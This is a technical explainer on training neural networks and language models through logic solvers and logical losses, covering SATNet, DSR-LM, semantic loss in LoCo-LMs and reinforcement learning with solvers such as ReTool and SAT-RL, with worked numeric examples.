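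Take the rule that a penguin can fly if it is a bird, and set "is a bird" to true. The smooth measure of how badly "can fly" violates the rule works out as

violation = (1 − cos θ)/2

This is 0 if "can fly" is true, 1 if it is false and 0.5 at a right angle, and it changes smoothly in between. SATNet adds up such terms for all the clauses, then repeatedly turns one arrow at a time to the position that makes the sum smallest, until the arrows stop moving. Wang and colleagues note that this procedure provably finds the best solution of the smooth problem, which may differ from that of the original MaxSAT problem. As in OptNet, the gradient comes from the equations that the final arrows satisfy. SATNet computes it with a similar procedure.

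SATNet learns its clauses during training by adjusting the weights that define them. The developer sets only the maximum number of clauses and does not need to supply the rules. A 9 × 9 Sudoku has 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each cell. After training on solved puzzles without the rules, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones.

That figure depends on how hard the puzzles are. When Defresne and colleagues reran SATNet, it solved between 95.1% and 99.8% of the original puzzles, which have an average of 36 digits filled in. On puzzles with only 17, the fewest that can determine a unique solution, it solved about 86%. In the comparison that accompanies SMTLayer, Z3 with the correct rules solved every one of the original puzzles in about 0.05 seconds each. SATNet was faster, at 0.01 seconds, but less reliable.

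### Learning what the symbols mean

Wang and colleagues also combined SATNet with an image network to solve visual Sudoku, in which the given digits are handwritten. The combination solved 63.2% of these puzzles and appeared to have learned to read digits and play Sudoku at the same time.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023) found that SATNet had been trained with labels for the digit images. The training target for each puzzle was the complete solved grid, including the cells that were already filled in, so every image of a digit came with a label. Without these labels, SATNet solved 0% of the puzzles. The obstacle is known as the symbol grounding problem, which is to learn which symbol an input stands for. Clauses about digits are meaningless until the images are matched to the right digits, but the system needs good clauses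 to find those matches.

At least two methods make the problem easier. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) first trains the system on the images without labels, and reports that SATNet then reaches full accuracy even though no labels leak. SMTLayer is given the rules, so the network only has to learn to read the digits. It solved 79.1% of the visual puzzles, and 66.0% after training on a tenth of the data, where SATNet solved none. Each pass over the full training set took 1,199 seconds, compared with 86.5 for SATNet.

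This problem should be smaller for a system like ConCoRD. Each variable in its solver corresponds to a sentence, such as "a penguin can fly", and the model's probability of answering "yes" is already related to that sentence before any training through the solver.

### DiLA: gradients that do not train the model

In *DiLA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 translates a problem into clauses and guesses an assignment of true/false values. A "differential logic layer" then improves the guess by gradient descent, which changes the assignment but leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged.

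The layer uses a smooth penalty for each clause, much like SATNet's. This penalty doesn't count violations exactly. For a clause with three options, it is 1 if none of them holds and 0 if one holds, but −1/3 if two hold. So after each step, the layer checks the clauses themselves. If some still fail, it adjusts the variable in those clauses with the steepest slope. If all the slopes are zero, it picks one of those variables at random and pushes it towards the opposite value.

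DiLA was fast on problems that have a solution. With 250 variables, it took 0.08 seconds, compared with 5.24 for Logic-LM. On eight harder problems, with up to 7,250 variables and 461,872 clauses, it took 12 to 99 seconds, while Z3 and Kissat, a leading SAT solver, had not finished after 10,000 seconds. The shorter times cannot include the time GPT-4 takes to generate its output, since some are as low as 0.01 seconds.

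The comparison favours DiLA in two ways. Zhang and colleagues left out problems that have no solution, which Z3 and Kissat can prove unsolvable but DiLA cannot. They also did not test a local search solver, although DiLA's layer works much like local search, an established technique that repeatedly changes one variable in a failed clause. GPT-4's guess can also be mostly correct before the layer changes anything. In one problem it set every variable to false, which was right for over 99% of them. DiLA may be a useful way to reduce solving time at inference, but it has no bearing on whether a language model can learn through a solver.

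### DSR-LM: a language model trained through a logic engine

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model this way in *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*. Their system, DSR-LM, answers questions from CLUTRR about family relationships that a story does not state directly, such as how Anne is related to Dorothy. It combines RoBERTa, a small language model with 123 million weights, with Scallop, a logic engine that works with probabilities.

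RoBERTa reads one to three sentences at a time, and a classifier on top of it gives a probability for each possible relationship between each pair of people. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "Rich is Dorothy's brother" and 0.8 to "Kim is Rich's daughter". Scallop applies the rule that a brother's daughter is a niece and multiplies the two:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Kim is therefore Dorothy's niece with probability 0.72. If the 0.9 rises by 0.01, the result rises by 0.008, so the slope is 0.8. The engine doesn't have to select a single answer during training, so the gradient can pass through it to RoBERTa. If several lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, Scallop combines their probabilities. It uses approximations because there can be a great many lines of reasoning.

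DSR-LM also avoids the break in the gradient that occurs when a model writes text. Its language model, RoBERTa, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of 20 relationships, plus one option for no relationship, instead of writing an encoding token by token. These probabilities change smoothly with RoBERTa's weights.

RoBERTa learned to identify single relationships with 84.69% accuracy from gradients passed through the engine, even though the training labels were only final answers, such as "niece". It did only slightly better, at 85.32%, when Zhang and colleagues trained it directly on labels for every relationship.

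DSR-LM also learned its rules. With 20 relationships there are 8,000 possible rules of the "brother's daughter" kind. A language model set their initial weights, and training adjusted them, with 150 rules in use at a time. Of the 92 rules with the highest weights after training, 70 were on the researchers' handwritten list of 92. Using the handwritten list instead raised accuracy only from 60.98% to 61.34%. Training also penalized contradictory relationships through a form of semantic loss. This penalty had a larger effect, as accuracy was 51.48% without it.

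An overall accuracy of 61% is low for a system whose logic is sound. The training stories needed only two or three facts, but the test stories needed up to ten. If each fact independently has an 85% chance of being right, all the facts are right 72% of the time when a story needs two and 20% of the time when it needs ten. Zhang and colleagues trace most failures to this first stage. For example, RoBERTa mistook two people at a father-daughter dance for husband and wife.

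Scallop handles a narrower range of logic than Z3. The SMTLayer paper reports that the puzzle about the three speakers could not be expressed in Scallop, because Scallop restricts how rules may use "not".

### A graphical-model layer that needs no solver in training

Defresne and colleagues use an exact solver for inference but not for training. Their network produces a discrete graphical model, here a table of costs for each pair of variables. At inference, a solver finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. In training, the program goes through the variables one at a time and computes the probability that the model gives to each one's correct value when all the others are set to theirs. Because only one variable is unknown at a time, this takes a short sum instead of a search.

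In the penguin example, each of ConCoRD's factors also involves at most two beliefs, so the same calculation works. With "is a bird" set to true, the scores are 12.67 if the penguin can fly and 1.9 if it cannot. The probability that it can fly is 12.67/(12.67 + 1.9) = 0.87, and the error is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. The slope of this error is −0.87 with respect to the cost of flying and +0.87 with respect to the cost of breaking the rule. Blackbox differentiation gave the same directions, but with a second solver call.

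In its plain form, this method failed completely on Sudoku. If the other eight cells in a row are filled in correctly, the rule for rows determines the ninth. Once the network has learned that rule, the error and the gradient are both close to zero, so the network never learns the rules for columns and squares. Defresne and colleagues solved the problem by ignoring ten randomly chosen other cells each time the network predicts a cell. If three of the ten are in the same row as the predicted cell, the rule for rows leaves four digits possible, and the network can do better only by learning the other rules.

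With this change, the network learned from 100 solved grids in about four minutes and then solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with 17 digits filled in. The researchers could also read the rules off the cost tables, which contained exactly the 810 pairs of cells that must differ in Sudoku, so the result should hold for every Sudoku. An earlier method from the same group, which called an exact solver during training, also solved every puzzle but took more than 50 hours to train on 1,000 grids. Solver calls are especially slow at the start of training, when the network has learned little and produces problems that are hard to solve.

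The method needs complete labels. For visual Sudoku without labels for the digit images, Defresne and colleagues used a solver to fill in the missing values, calling it once per training example. They started with the puzzles that had the fewest images to keep these calls short. The trained system solved about 93% of the puzzles. It would have solved around 71% without the solver's corrections to misread digits.

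The largest application was protein design, which means choosing one of 20 amino acids for each position so that the protein folds into a given shape. Trained on 17,000 proteins, the system chose the natural amino acid at 48.4% of positions, compared with 45.1% without the random omissions. For proteins with hundreds of positions, Defresne and colleagues used an approximate solver at inference.

### Using these methods with a language model

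The table compares what each method requires. It leaves out DiLA, which does not train a model.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Solver calls per training example | What runs at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox differentiation | Constraints and right solutions | 2 | Exact solver |
| Identity | Constraints and right solutions | 1 | Exact solver |
| Random perturbation | Constraints and right solutions | Several | Exact solver |
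| SMTLayer | Rules and right final answers | 1, or 2 if the answer is wrong | Z3 |
| SATNet | Right solutions | None, but the smooth solver runs | Smooth solver |
| DSR-LM | Right final answers and some consistency rules | None, but the logic engine runs | Logic engine |
| Graphical-model layer | Right solutions | None, or 1 if labels are missing | Exact or approximate solver |

Every method in the table keeps a solver or a smooth replacement at inference. These methods address the difficulty of training through a solver, but they don't reduce the extra computation each query requires.

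Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers could use blackbox differentiation to train ConCoRD's models through the solver. At up to 0.6 seconds per BeliefBank batch, two solver calls for each of the 85 entities would take less than two minutes per pass through the data, compared with two hours for finite differences. The method also suits ConCoRD's solver, which minimises a weighted sum. However, early training may produce harder problems that run into the time limit, and Vlastelica and colleagues warn that part of their theory no longer holds if the solver returns an approximate solution.

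It is less clear how much ConCoRD would gain. The flag experiment had no labels for the positions of the capitals, so the error had to pass through the solver to reach the network. ConCoRD's solver returns a truth value for each belief it receives, so a developer with the correct truth values can train the question-answering model on them without the solver. The gradient through the solver would mainly help with the confidence in each relation, such as the 0.9 for "birds can fly", since BeliefBank has no labels for these confidences. It would also direct training towards the mistakes that remain after the solver's corrections.

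For systems like Logic-LM, none of these methods restores the gradients lost when the model writes the encoding as text. DSR-LM's fixed list of possible facts is practical for 20 family relationships, but a general translator must be able to write conditions that nobody listed in advance.

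## Training with a logical loss so that no solver is needed

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tune a language model with a loss that penalizes it for giving probability to sets of answers that break a logical rule. This avoids training through a solver, and the resulting models, called LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models), answer without one.

### Turning a rule into a training error

LoCo-LMs use semantic loss, a training error that *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced for small networks. The program considers every combination of truth values for the facts in a rule and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule. The loss is minus the logarithm of that sum.

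Take the rule "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet", with the same probabilities as before, 0.95 for "is a bird" and 0.4 for "has feet":

| A sparrow is a bird | A sparrow has feet | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | holds |
| yes | no | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | broken |
| no | yes | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | holds |
| no | no | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | holds |

The probabilities of the three rows where the rule holds add up to 0.43, so the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.844. If the model gave the second row zero probability, the sum would be 1 and the loss would be 0.

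With a for the probability of "is a bird" and b for that of "has feet", the sum simplifies to

P(rule) = 1 − a(1 − b)

The slopes of this sum are −0.6 in a and 0.95 in b. Dividing by −0.43 gives the slopes of the loss, +1.40 in a and −2.21 in b. These slopes give gradient descent a direction for each probability, whereas a solver's output has a slope of zero in both. Backpropagation can then carry these slopes back to the model's weights.

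Xu and colleagues derive this formula from a list of requirements and prove that only the formula and its multiples meet them all. One requirement is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss, which implies that two ways of writing the same rule have the same loss. Fuzzy logic, an older approach that replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth, lacks this property. When Xu and colleagues tried it on the rule that exactly one option holds, one way of writing the rule gave a constant value of 1, from which a network can learn nothing.

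In one test of semantic loss, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid. The loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were fully correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual steps fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. In another test, on recognising handwritten digits, the loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 images had labels, but made no difference when all of them did.

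### Satisfying the rule by denying the premise

The slope of −2.21 raises the probability that a sparrow has feet, as it should, but the slope of +1.40 lowers the probability that a sparrow is a bird. Lowering it also makes the rule more likely to hold, because a rule about birds holds automatically for anything that isn't a bird.

This does more harm when the model is less sure of "is a bird". Training changes the scores behind the probabilities, so each slope has to be multiplied by p(1 − p), as in the earlier toy model. This gives +0.07 for "is a bird" and −0.53 for "has feet". One step of size 1 lowers the first probability only from 0.950 to 0.947 and raises the second from 0.40 to 0.53. If the model had started at 0.55 for "is a bird", a step of the same size would lower it to 0.495 and raise "has feet" only to 0.45. The model would then answer no to both questions, which is the mistake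 that ConCoRD's solver makes at the same probability.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and traces much of it to examples that have little to do with the rule. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to "a computer is a bird" and 0.1 to "a computer has feet". The rule already holds with probability 0.955, but the loss still pushes down the score for "is a bird" nearly ten times as hard as it pushes up the score for "has feet". Over thousands of such examples, a model can learn to call nothing a bird. In a test with coloured shapes, a network that had classified colours correctly stopped classifying anything as blue after training with a rule about blue objects. The paper reduces the bias by giving less weight to examples whose loss is already small, for instance by squaring the loss.

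In the workshop version of their paper, Calanzone and colleagues warn that the rule alone "can hinder factuality", and they add the premise to the rule whenever they know it to be true. With "a sparrow is a bird" added, only the first row of the table counts toward the sum, which is 0.38. The loss is 0.968 and its slopes are −1.05 and −2.50, so training now raises both probabilities.

This loss equals −ln 0.95 − ln 0.4, which is the ordinary training error (cross-entropy) for answering yes to both questions. For a true premise, then, semantic loss is equivalent to applying the rule first and training on the resulting answers. Calanzone and colleagues describe this case as "a special kind of cross-entropy". If the premise is known to be false, as in "a computer is a bird", the sum reduces to 1 − a. The loss then trains the model to deny the premise but does not train it on whether a computer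 has feet.

Unlike labels, semantic loss can train a model with a rule that leaves the answer open, such as the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If a model gives 0.9 to "an albatross is an organism" and 0.8 to "an albatross is not an organism", the rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The slope of the loss is +2.31 with respect to the statement's probability and +3.08 with respect to its negation's. Training therefore lowers both probabilities, the negation's faster, without a label for either.

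The most complex rule Calanzone and colleagues train on combines the known premise, the implication, and the negation rule for both statements. If the premise is true, this rule again determines every answer. If it is false, the model can give either answer on whether a computer has feet, but it must give the opposite answer on whether a computer does not have feet.

### How a circuit avoids listing every combination

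The sparrow rule has four combinations of truth values, but a rule about 30 facts has more than a billion. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy a rule is called weighted model counting, where "model" means a satisfying combination, not a language model.

Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, whereas SAT involves only deciding whether a solution exists. Weighted model counting is at least as hard as SAT because it can be used to solve it. If every fact has probability 0.5, each combination of n facts has probability 1/2^n, so the sum over the combinations that satisfy the formula is their number divided by 2^n. If the sum is above zero, the formula has a solution.

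Calanzone and colleagues avoid the list by compiling each rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same sum. One of their examples has two conditions: an albatross that is a bird is an animal, and an albatross that breathes is an animal. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both. The circuit splits them into two cases. If the albatross is an animal, both conditions hold whatever else is true. If it is not, it must neither be a bird nor breathe. With a, b and c for the probabilities of "is a bird", "breathes" and "is an animal",

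P(rule) = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − b)

If a, b and c are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.801. Ten conditions of this kind would give 2,048 combinations, but the formula would need only one addition and ten multiplications.

The shortcut works because the two cases cannot both hold, so the circuit never counts a combination twice, and because the factors in each product concern different facts. Any circuit with these properties can compute the sum and its slopes in time proportional to the circuit's size. However, some rules have no small circuit, and compiling them can take exponential time.

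BeliefBank's rules connect only two facts each. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, the 14,005 rules that apply to the training facts would take 35 seconds per pass. Over five passes, that would be about 8% of the training time. The compiler is itself a symbolic reasoning program, but it runs only during training.

### Results on BeliefBank

Calanzone and colleagues first trained Macaw-Large, which they also used with ConCoRD. The training set covered seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. They trained the model on the rules and the 796 facts that serve as premises, then tested it on 85 other entities.

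| Macaw-Large | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| With ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the same facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The trained model beat ConCoRD on both scores without a solver. Part of its lead in consistency comes from the test, which applies the same general rules used in the semantic loss to new animals and plants, whereas ConCoRD had to rely on its NLI model. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that the transfer worked because the training and test entities are similar, so that what the model learned about albatrosses, for example, helps with eagles.

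Ordinary training did badly because about 90% of the facts are false, and the model learned to answer no to nearly everything. It also had no labels for the conclusions, which semantic loss obtained from the rules. Calanzone and colleagues did not test a fairer comparison, which would have applied the rules to the known facts and then used ordinary training on the results. They tested ordinary training on random samples that included some conclusions. With 10% of all the training facts, it reached an F1 of 0.91 and a consistency of 0.90, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for semantic loss. With 75%, both had a consistency of 0.98, and ordinary training had the higher F1, 0.97 to 0.95. Semantic loss seems most useful when a developer has good rules but few labelled facts.

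Training with a logical loss also saved time. According to the workshop paper, training took 2,124 seconds, and the trained model then needed 1,264 seconds less than ConCoRD for each run over BeliefBank. The time saved therefore equaled the training time after about 1.7 runs, or about 23,000 questions. This comparison leaves out the work of collecting the facts and rules. A developer who changes the rules also has to train the model again.

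Calanzone and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model, and compared the result with a version ten times larger. The average in the table covers six scores. The three not shown include consistency with reversed rules, such as "if it has no feet, it is not a bird", and versions of the rule scores that use the model's own beliefs as premises.

| Model | Factual F1 | Implication | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
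|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication rule only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| 7B, combined rule | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

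The combined rule nearly doubled the small model's average, raising it well above the 70B model's. The same training raised the average of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, from 0.52 to 0.78. All of these models are much weaker than today's, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

### Testing the claims

The model trained only on implications scored 0.98 for facts but 0.01 for negation, which means it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. In effect, it ignored the word "not", and would label both "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is not a bird" as true. The untrained model had scored 0.34 for negation, so training on one rule made the model much worse at another. The model trained on the combined rule avoids this problem, but scores only 0.75 for facts.

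The choice of answer words also affects accuracy. On reversed rules, the implication-only model scored 0.07 when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 0.96 when it had to answer "right" or "wrong". A solver's result would not vary this way if it received the same encoding each time. The combined rule was steadier, with averages between 0.77 and 0.83 across four pairs of answer words.

Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to EntailmentBank, a collection of science statements arranged in trees, where each conclusion follows from the statements below it. Every statement in EntailmentBank is true, so a model that always answers "yes" satisfies every implication, and the scores cannot distinguish it from a model that reasons well. Averaged over two prompt formats, the implication-only model scored 0.98 at every depth of tree, while the untrained model's score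 fell from 0.87 at depth one to 0.63 at depth five. When the possible answers were "yes" and "no", the implication-only model answered "yes" 2,557 times and never answered "no", with 78 invalid answers. The model trained only on negation also never answered "no" in this format, and it scored 0.99 without any training on implications.

The combined-rule model did sometimes answer no, but it scored 0.69 at depth one, below the untrained model, and outscored that model only from depth three onwards. On ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts, training on six broad categories such as dogs and boats raised the model's factual score on more specific kinds from 0.21 to 0.72 but lowered its score on reversed rules from 0.84 to 0.59.

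The training does some harm to the model's fluency, despite the claim that it does none. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 52 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it had 52 equally likely next tokens to choose from. Training with the combined rule raised perplexity from 52 to 62, or by about a fifth. Ordinary training on the facts raised it much more, to 117.

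### Certainty without evidence

Semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of facts as if the facts were independent. Calanzone and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many language models use their internal state to compute each answer separately, but they acknowledge that the assumption can bias what the model learns.

Suppose the only information a model has about dunnocks is that they have feathers if they are birds and have none if they are not. It could sensibly assign a probability of 0.5 to both "is a bird" and "has feathers", and these beliefs don't conflict. But multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.25 chance of a bird without feathers, so the loss for the rule "birds have feathers" is 0.288 instead of 0. The loss reaches 0 only if the model becomes certain that a dunnock is not a bird or certain that it has feathers.

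The negation rule shows the problem more clearly. A model that gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation is undecided but consistent, yet its loss is 0.693 and would fall to 0 only if the model were completely certain of one of the two. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that, for rules in general, a model that treats facts as independent can reach the minimum loss only by being certain of enough facts to guarantee the rule. They also prove that the best solutions are usually separated from one another, which makes training harder. The negation rule has two such solutions, yes/no and no/yes, and halfway between them, at 0.5 each, the slopes of the loss are zero.

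Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute this diagnosis and attribute the bias to training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They tested this with a traffic light that may not show red and green together, and saw no drift towards certainty when they also trained on examples that break the rule. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, responded by proving that a model that assumes independence can never represent uncertainty over some combinations of facts.

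The two positions are partly compatible, since one concerns what training does and the other what the model can express. Faronius and Dos Martires's remedy does not help LoCo-LMs directly, because LoCo-LMs' rules are supposed to hold in every case and no examples break them. However, the bias matters less when known facts and rules settle every answer, since the developer then wants certainty.

### Rules known in advance, and no guarantee

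The rules must be available before training and must be correct. ConCoRD's confidence of 0.9 in "birds can fly" allows for exceptions such as penguins, but semantic loss treats the rule as certain. Calanzone and colleagues hope that a model trained on "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" will infer that a cockerel can fly too, but the same generalisation would lead it to infer wrongly that a penguin can fly. They reply that most collections of rules are well curated, though they agree that training on wrong rules can damage both consistency and fluency.

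For missing rules, they recommend training on the kinds the application will need or, when in doubt, on all kinds combined. They also point out that learning one kind of rule often helps with others. Training on negation alone, for example, raised consistency with reversed rules from 0.47 to 0.72.

A language model could also write the rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests this and uses the rules to train other networks. Even when the rules were equivalent to the correct ones, adding semantic loss changed the average F1 by at most 0.02. The paper suggests that ordinary training had already made most invalid combinations improbable. Gains were larger on tightly constrained tasks, at 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku.

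Training also does not guarantee consistency. It makes violations less likely, but they can still occur, including on new entities or wordings. It does remove the inconsistency between batches that affects solvers without memory, because the model answers each question separately. Calanzone and colleagues note that a developer can still attach a solver to a LoCo-LM to address the remaining violations. They expect this to improve consistency further, but they report no test of it. The solver should have fewer conflicts to resolve, but running it would bring back the extra computation at inference that the training was meant to avoid.

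### Logical losses for generated text

LoCo-LMs handle one short answer at a time. Applying the same idea to longer text is much harder, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. For example, the probability that the fifth token is "bird" is a sum over every possible choice of the first four, which is about 6 × 10^18 sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) points out that computing the probability of a condition on even a single token is #P-hard for autoregressive models.

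One solution is to compute the loss only over texts close to a sample generated by the model. For each position in the sample, the program computes how likely each possible token would be if the other tokens stayed the same. For a Sudoku grid of 81 cells, this means scoring 81 × 9 = 729 variations. The program treats these probabilities as independent and passes them through a circuit, as in ordinary semantic loss. The loss penalises probability on nearby texts that break the rule, but leaves out texts that differ from the sample in many places at once.

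Ahmed and colleagues found that this made a network's Sudoku solutions and paths across game maps more accurate and more often valid. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, with a rule that forbids a list of toxic words. Its output became much less toxic, and its perplexity barely rose. But a word list is a very simple rule, so this result is little evidence of whether the method could keep the claims in a long answer consistent.

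Some later work uses the name "semantic loss" for something simpler. Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, trained a small model to say whether one event leads to another through a chain of causes. After ordinary training, the model answered yes to every question and got 27.7% right, while with an added semantic loss it got 70.4% right. But the added term is the ordinary training loss again (minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer) with a small weight, and it includes no rule linking one answer to another. The model also got 70.1% right before any training, so this is weak evidence for logical losses.

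*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities to measure consistency in twelve models of up to 14 billion weights, trained only to predict the next token. The models satisfied the negation rule better than chance in only 16% to 23% of cases, whatever their size. On implications, larger models did worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance in 79.7% of cases and the largest tested in 45.2%. The larger models tended to give more probability to a specific claim, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", than to the broader claim that a golden retriever is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, but the results suggest that scaling up next-token training does not by itself produce this consistency.

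Richardson and colleagues also show that next-token training is a special case of semantic loss. The rule in this case is that every token in the training text is a valid continuation at its position, and only one combination of truth values satisfies it. An implication between two facts allows three of the four possible combinations and a negation rule allows two, so each gives the model less information. They calculate this information as 0.4 bits for an implication, 1 bit for a negation rule and 20 bits for a text of 20 tokens. They conclude that replacing next-token training with looser rules may weaken the training signal, and that the rules may be more useful for finding the examples a model should learn from. Their argument is based only on the formulas, since they did not train models with these losses at scale.

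## Training a model to call a solver by reinforcement learning

A logical loss works for rules known before training, but a model that writes encodings for a solver gets new conditions with every problem. Reinforcement learning can train such a model by making high-scoring texts more likely, which doesn't require a gradient through the text or the solver.

### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the model. Here it consists of the parser, the solver and a program that compares the solver's result with the known answer. The environment takes a finished text y and returns a number, the reward R(y). Training tries to raise the average reward J, in which each text counts in proportion to its probability p(y):

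J = sum over all y of p(y) × R(y)

slope of J = sum over all y of (slope of p(y)) × R(y)

slope of J = sum over all y of p(y) × (slope of ln p(y)) × R(y)

The slopes are with respect to any one weight in the model. The second line takes the slope of p(y) but not of R(y), because the score of a given text does not depend on the weights. The third line follows because the slope of ln p(y) is the slope of p(y) divided by p(y). This line is an average over texts that the model writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling some texts, multiplying each text's score by the slope of ln p(y), and averaging the results. Backpropagation can compute that slope as in next-token training, because ln p(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens.

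Suppose a model translating the vehicle puzzle leans the wrong way. It gives probability 0.3 to the encoding with "minivan > convertible", which leads the solver to the right answer and earns a reward of 1. It gives 0.7 to the encoding with "minivan < convertible", which earns 0. Let d be the score of the right encoding minus the score of the wrong one, so that the right one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The slope of its log-probability in d is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the slope for the wrong one is −0.3. The average is

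slope of J in d = 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × 0 = 0.21

A step of size 1 raises the probability of the right encoding from 0.30 to 0.35, and after four steps it is the more likely of the two. The average reward changes smoothly with d, even though the solver's answer still jumps.

### What sampling costs

The sum is easy to compute with two possible texts, but a real model can write far too many, so the developer has to estimate the slope from samples. In the example, a single attempt gives an estimate of 0.7 if the encoding is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.32, which is larger than the slope itself. Averaging eight attempts cuts the standard deviation to 0.11, but there is still a 6% chance that all eight are wrong and the estimate is zero. If the right encoding had a probability of only 0.01, all eight would be wrong 92% of the time, and most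 of the computation would produce no update to the model.

Subtracting the average reward from each reward reduces the noise. With 0.3 subtracted, a right attempt gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and a wrong one gives (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09. The average is still 0.21, but the standard deviation falls to 0.18. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, computes the average reward over a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts it from each reward, and divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the differences are zero and the group has no effect on training.

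Blackbox differentiation needs two solver calls per training example. Reinforcement learning with a group of eight attempts per example needs eight solver runs, or more if the model calls the solver repeatedly. The model also has to write eight texts, each of which may be thousands of tokens long. If the reward depends only on the final result, it also takes many attempts to distinguish the correct conditions in an encoding from the wrong ones.

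### ReTool: training around a tool's output

The derivation assumes that the model wrote the whole text, but many systems let it call a tool partway through its reasoning. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to use a Python interpreter this way. When the model finishes a block of code, generation pauses while the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The sandbox adds the result or error message to the text, and the model continues from there.

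The text now includes the interpreter's output, which the model did not write. Feng and colleagues exclude it from the training loss, so only the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens contribute to the gradient. Otherwise training would also push the model to predict that output. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They give no extra reward for code that runs, to reduce the risk that the model would earn it without solving the problem.

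They tested the method on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 26.7% of the 2024 problems right, and 40.9% after supervised training on examples of tool use. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the interpreter, it got 67.0%. A version that reasoned only in words reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

### SAT-RL: rewarding the encoding as well as the answer

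*SAT-RL*, by Jialiang Sun and Kuldeep Meel, adapts this design to logic solvers. As a warm-up, the model is first trained with supervision on 1,260 examples that pair a problem with a working solver program. The examples cover 16 kinds of task, such as Sudoku and the travelling salesman problem. Each kind comes in three forms: deciding whether a solution exists, finding one, and counting how many there are.

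Reinforcement learning then uses 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench. Its makers generated each puzzle from a SAT formula and had a language model turn the clauses into sentences. The question is always whether all the conditions can hold together. The model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, and each attempt can earn four rewards:

- Format: 0.1 if a program can find the final answer in the text.
- Correctness: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing is worse on average than admitting ignorance.
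- Working code: 0.1 if the last solver call runs without compilation errors and uses the solver library named in the prompt, which the program picks at random from five.
- Logical equivalence: 1 if the encoding means the same as the formula behind the puzzle. Z3 checks this by looking for an assignment on which the two disagree.

The equivalence check tests whether two sets of conditions have the same logical meaning, even if they are written differently. In one puzzle, A, B and C mean that the experiments by Anna, Ben and Clara, respectively, succeeded, and the conditions are "C or not A", "C or not B", "not C or not B" and "C or B". The model left out the first condition but still earned the full reward of 2.2, because the second and fourth together force C to be true, which makes the first true as well.

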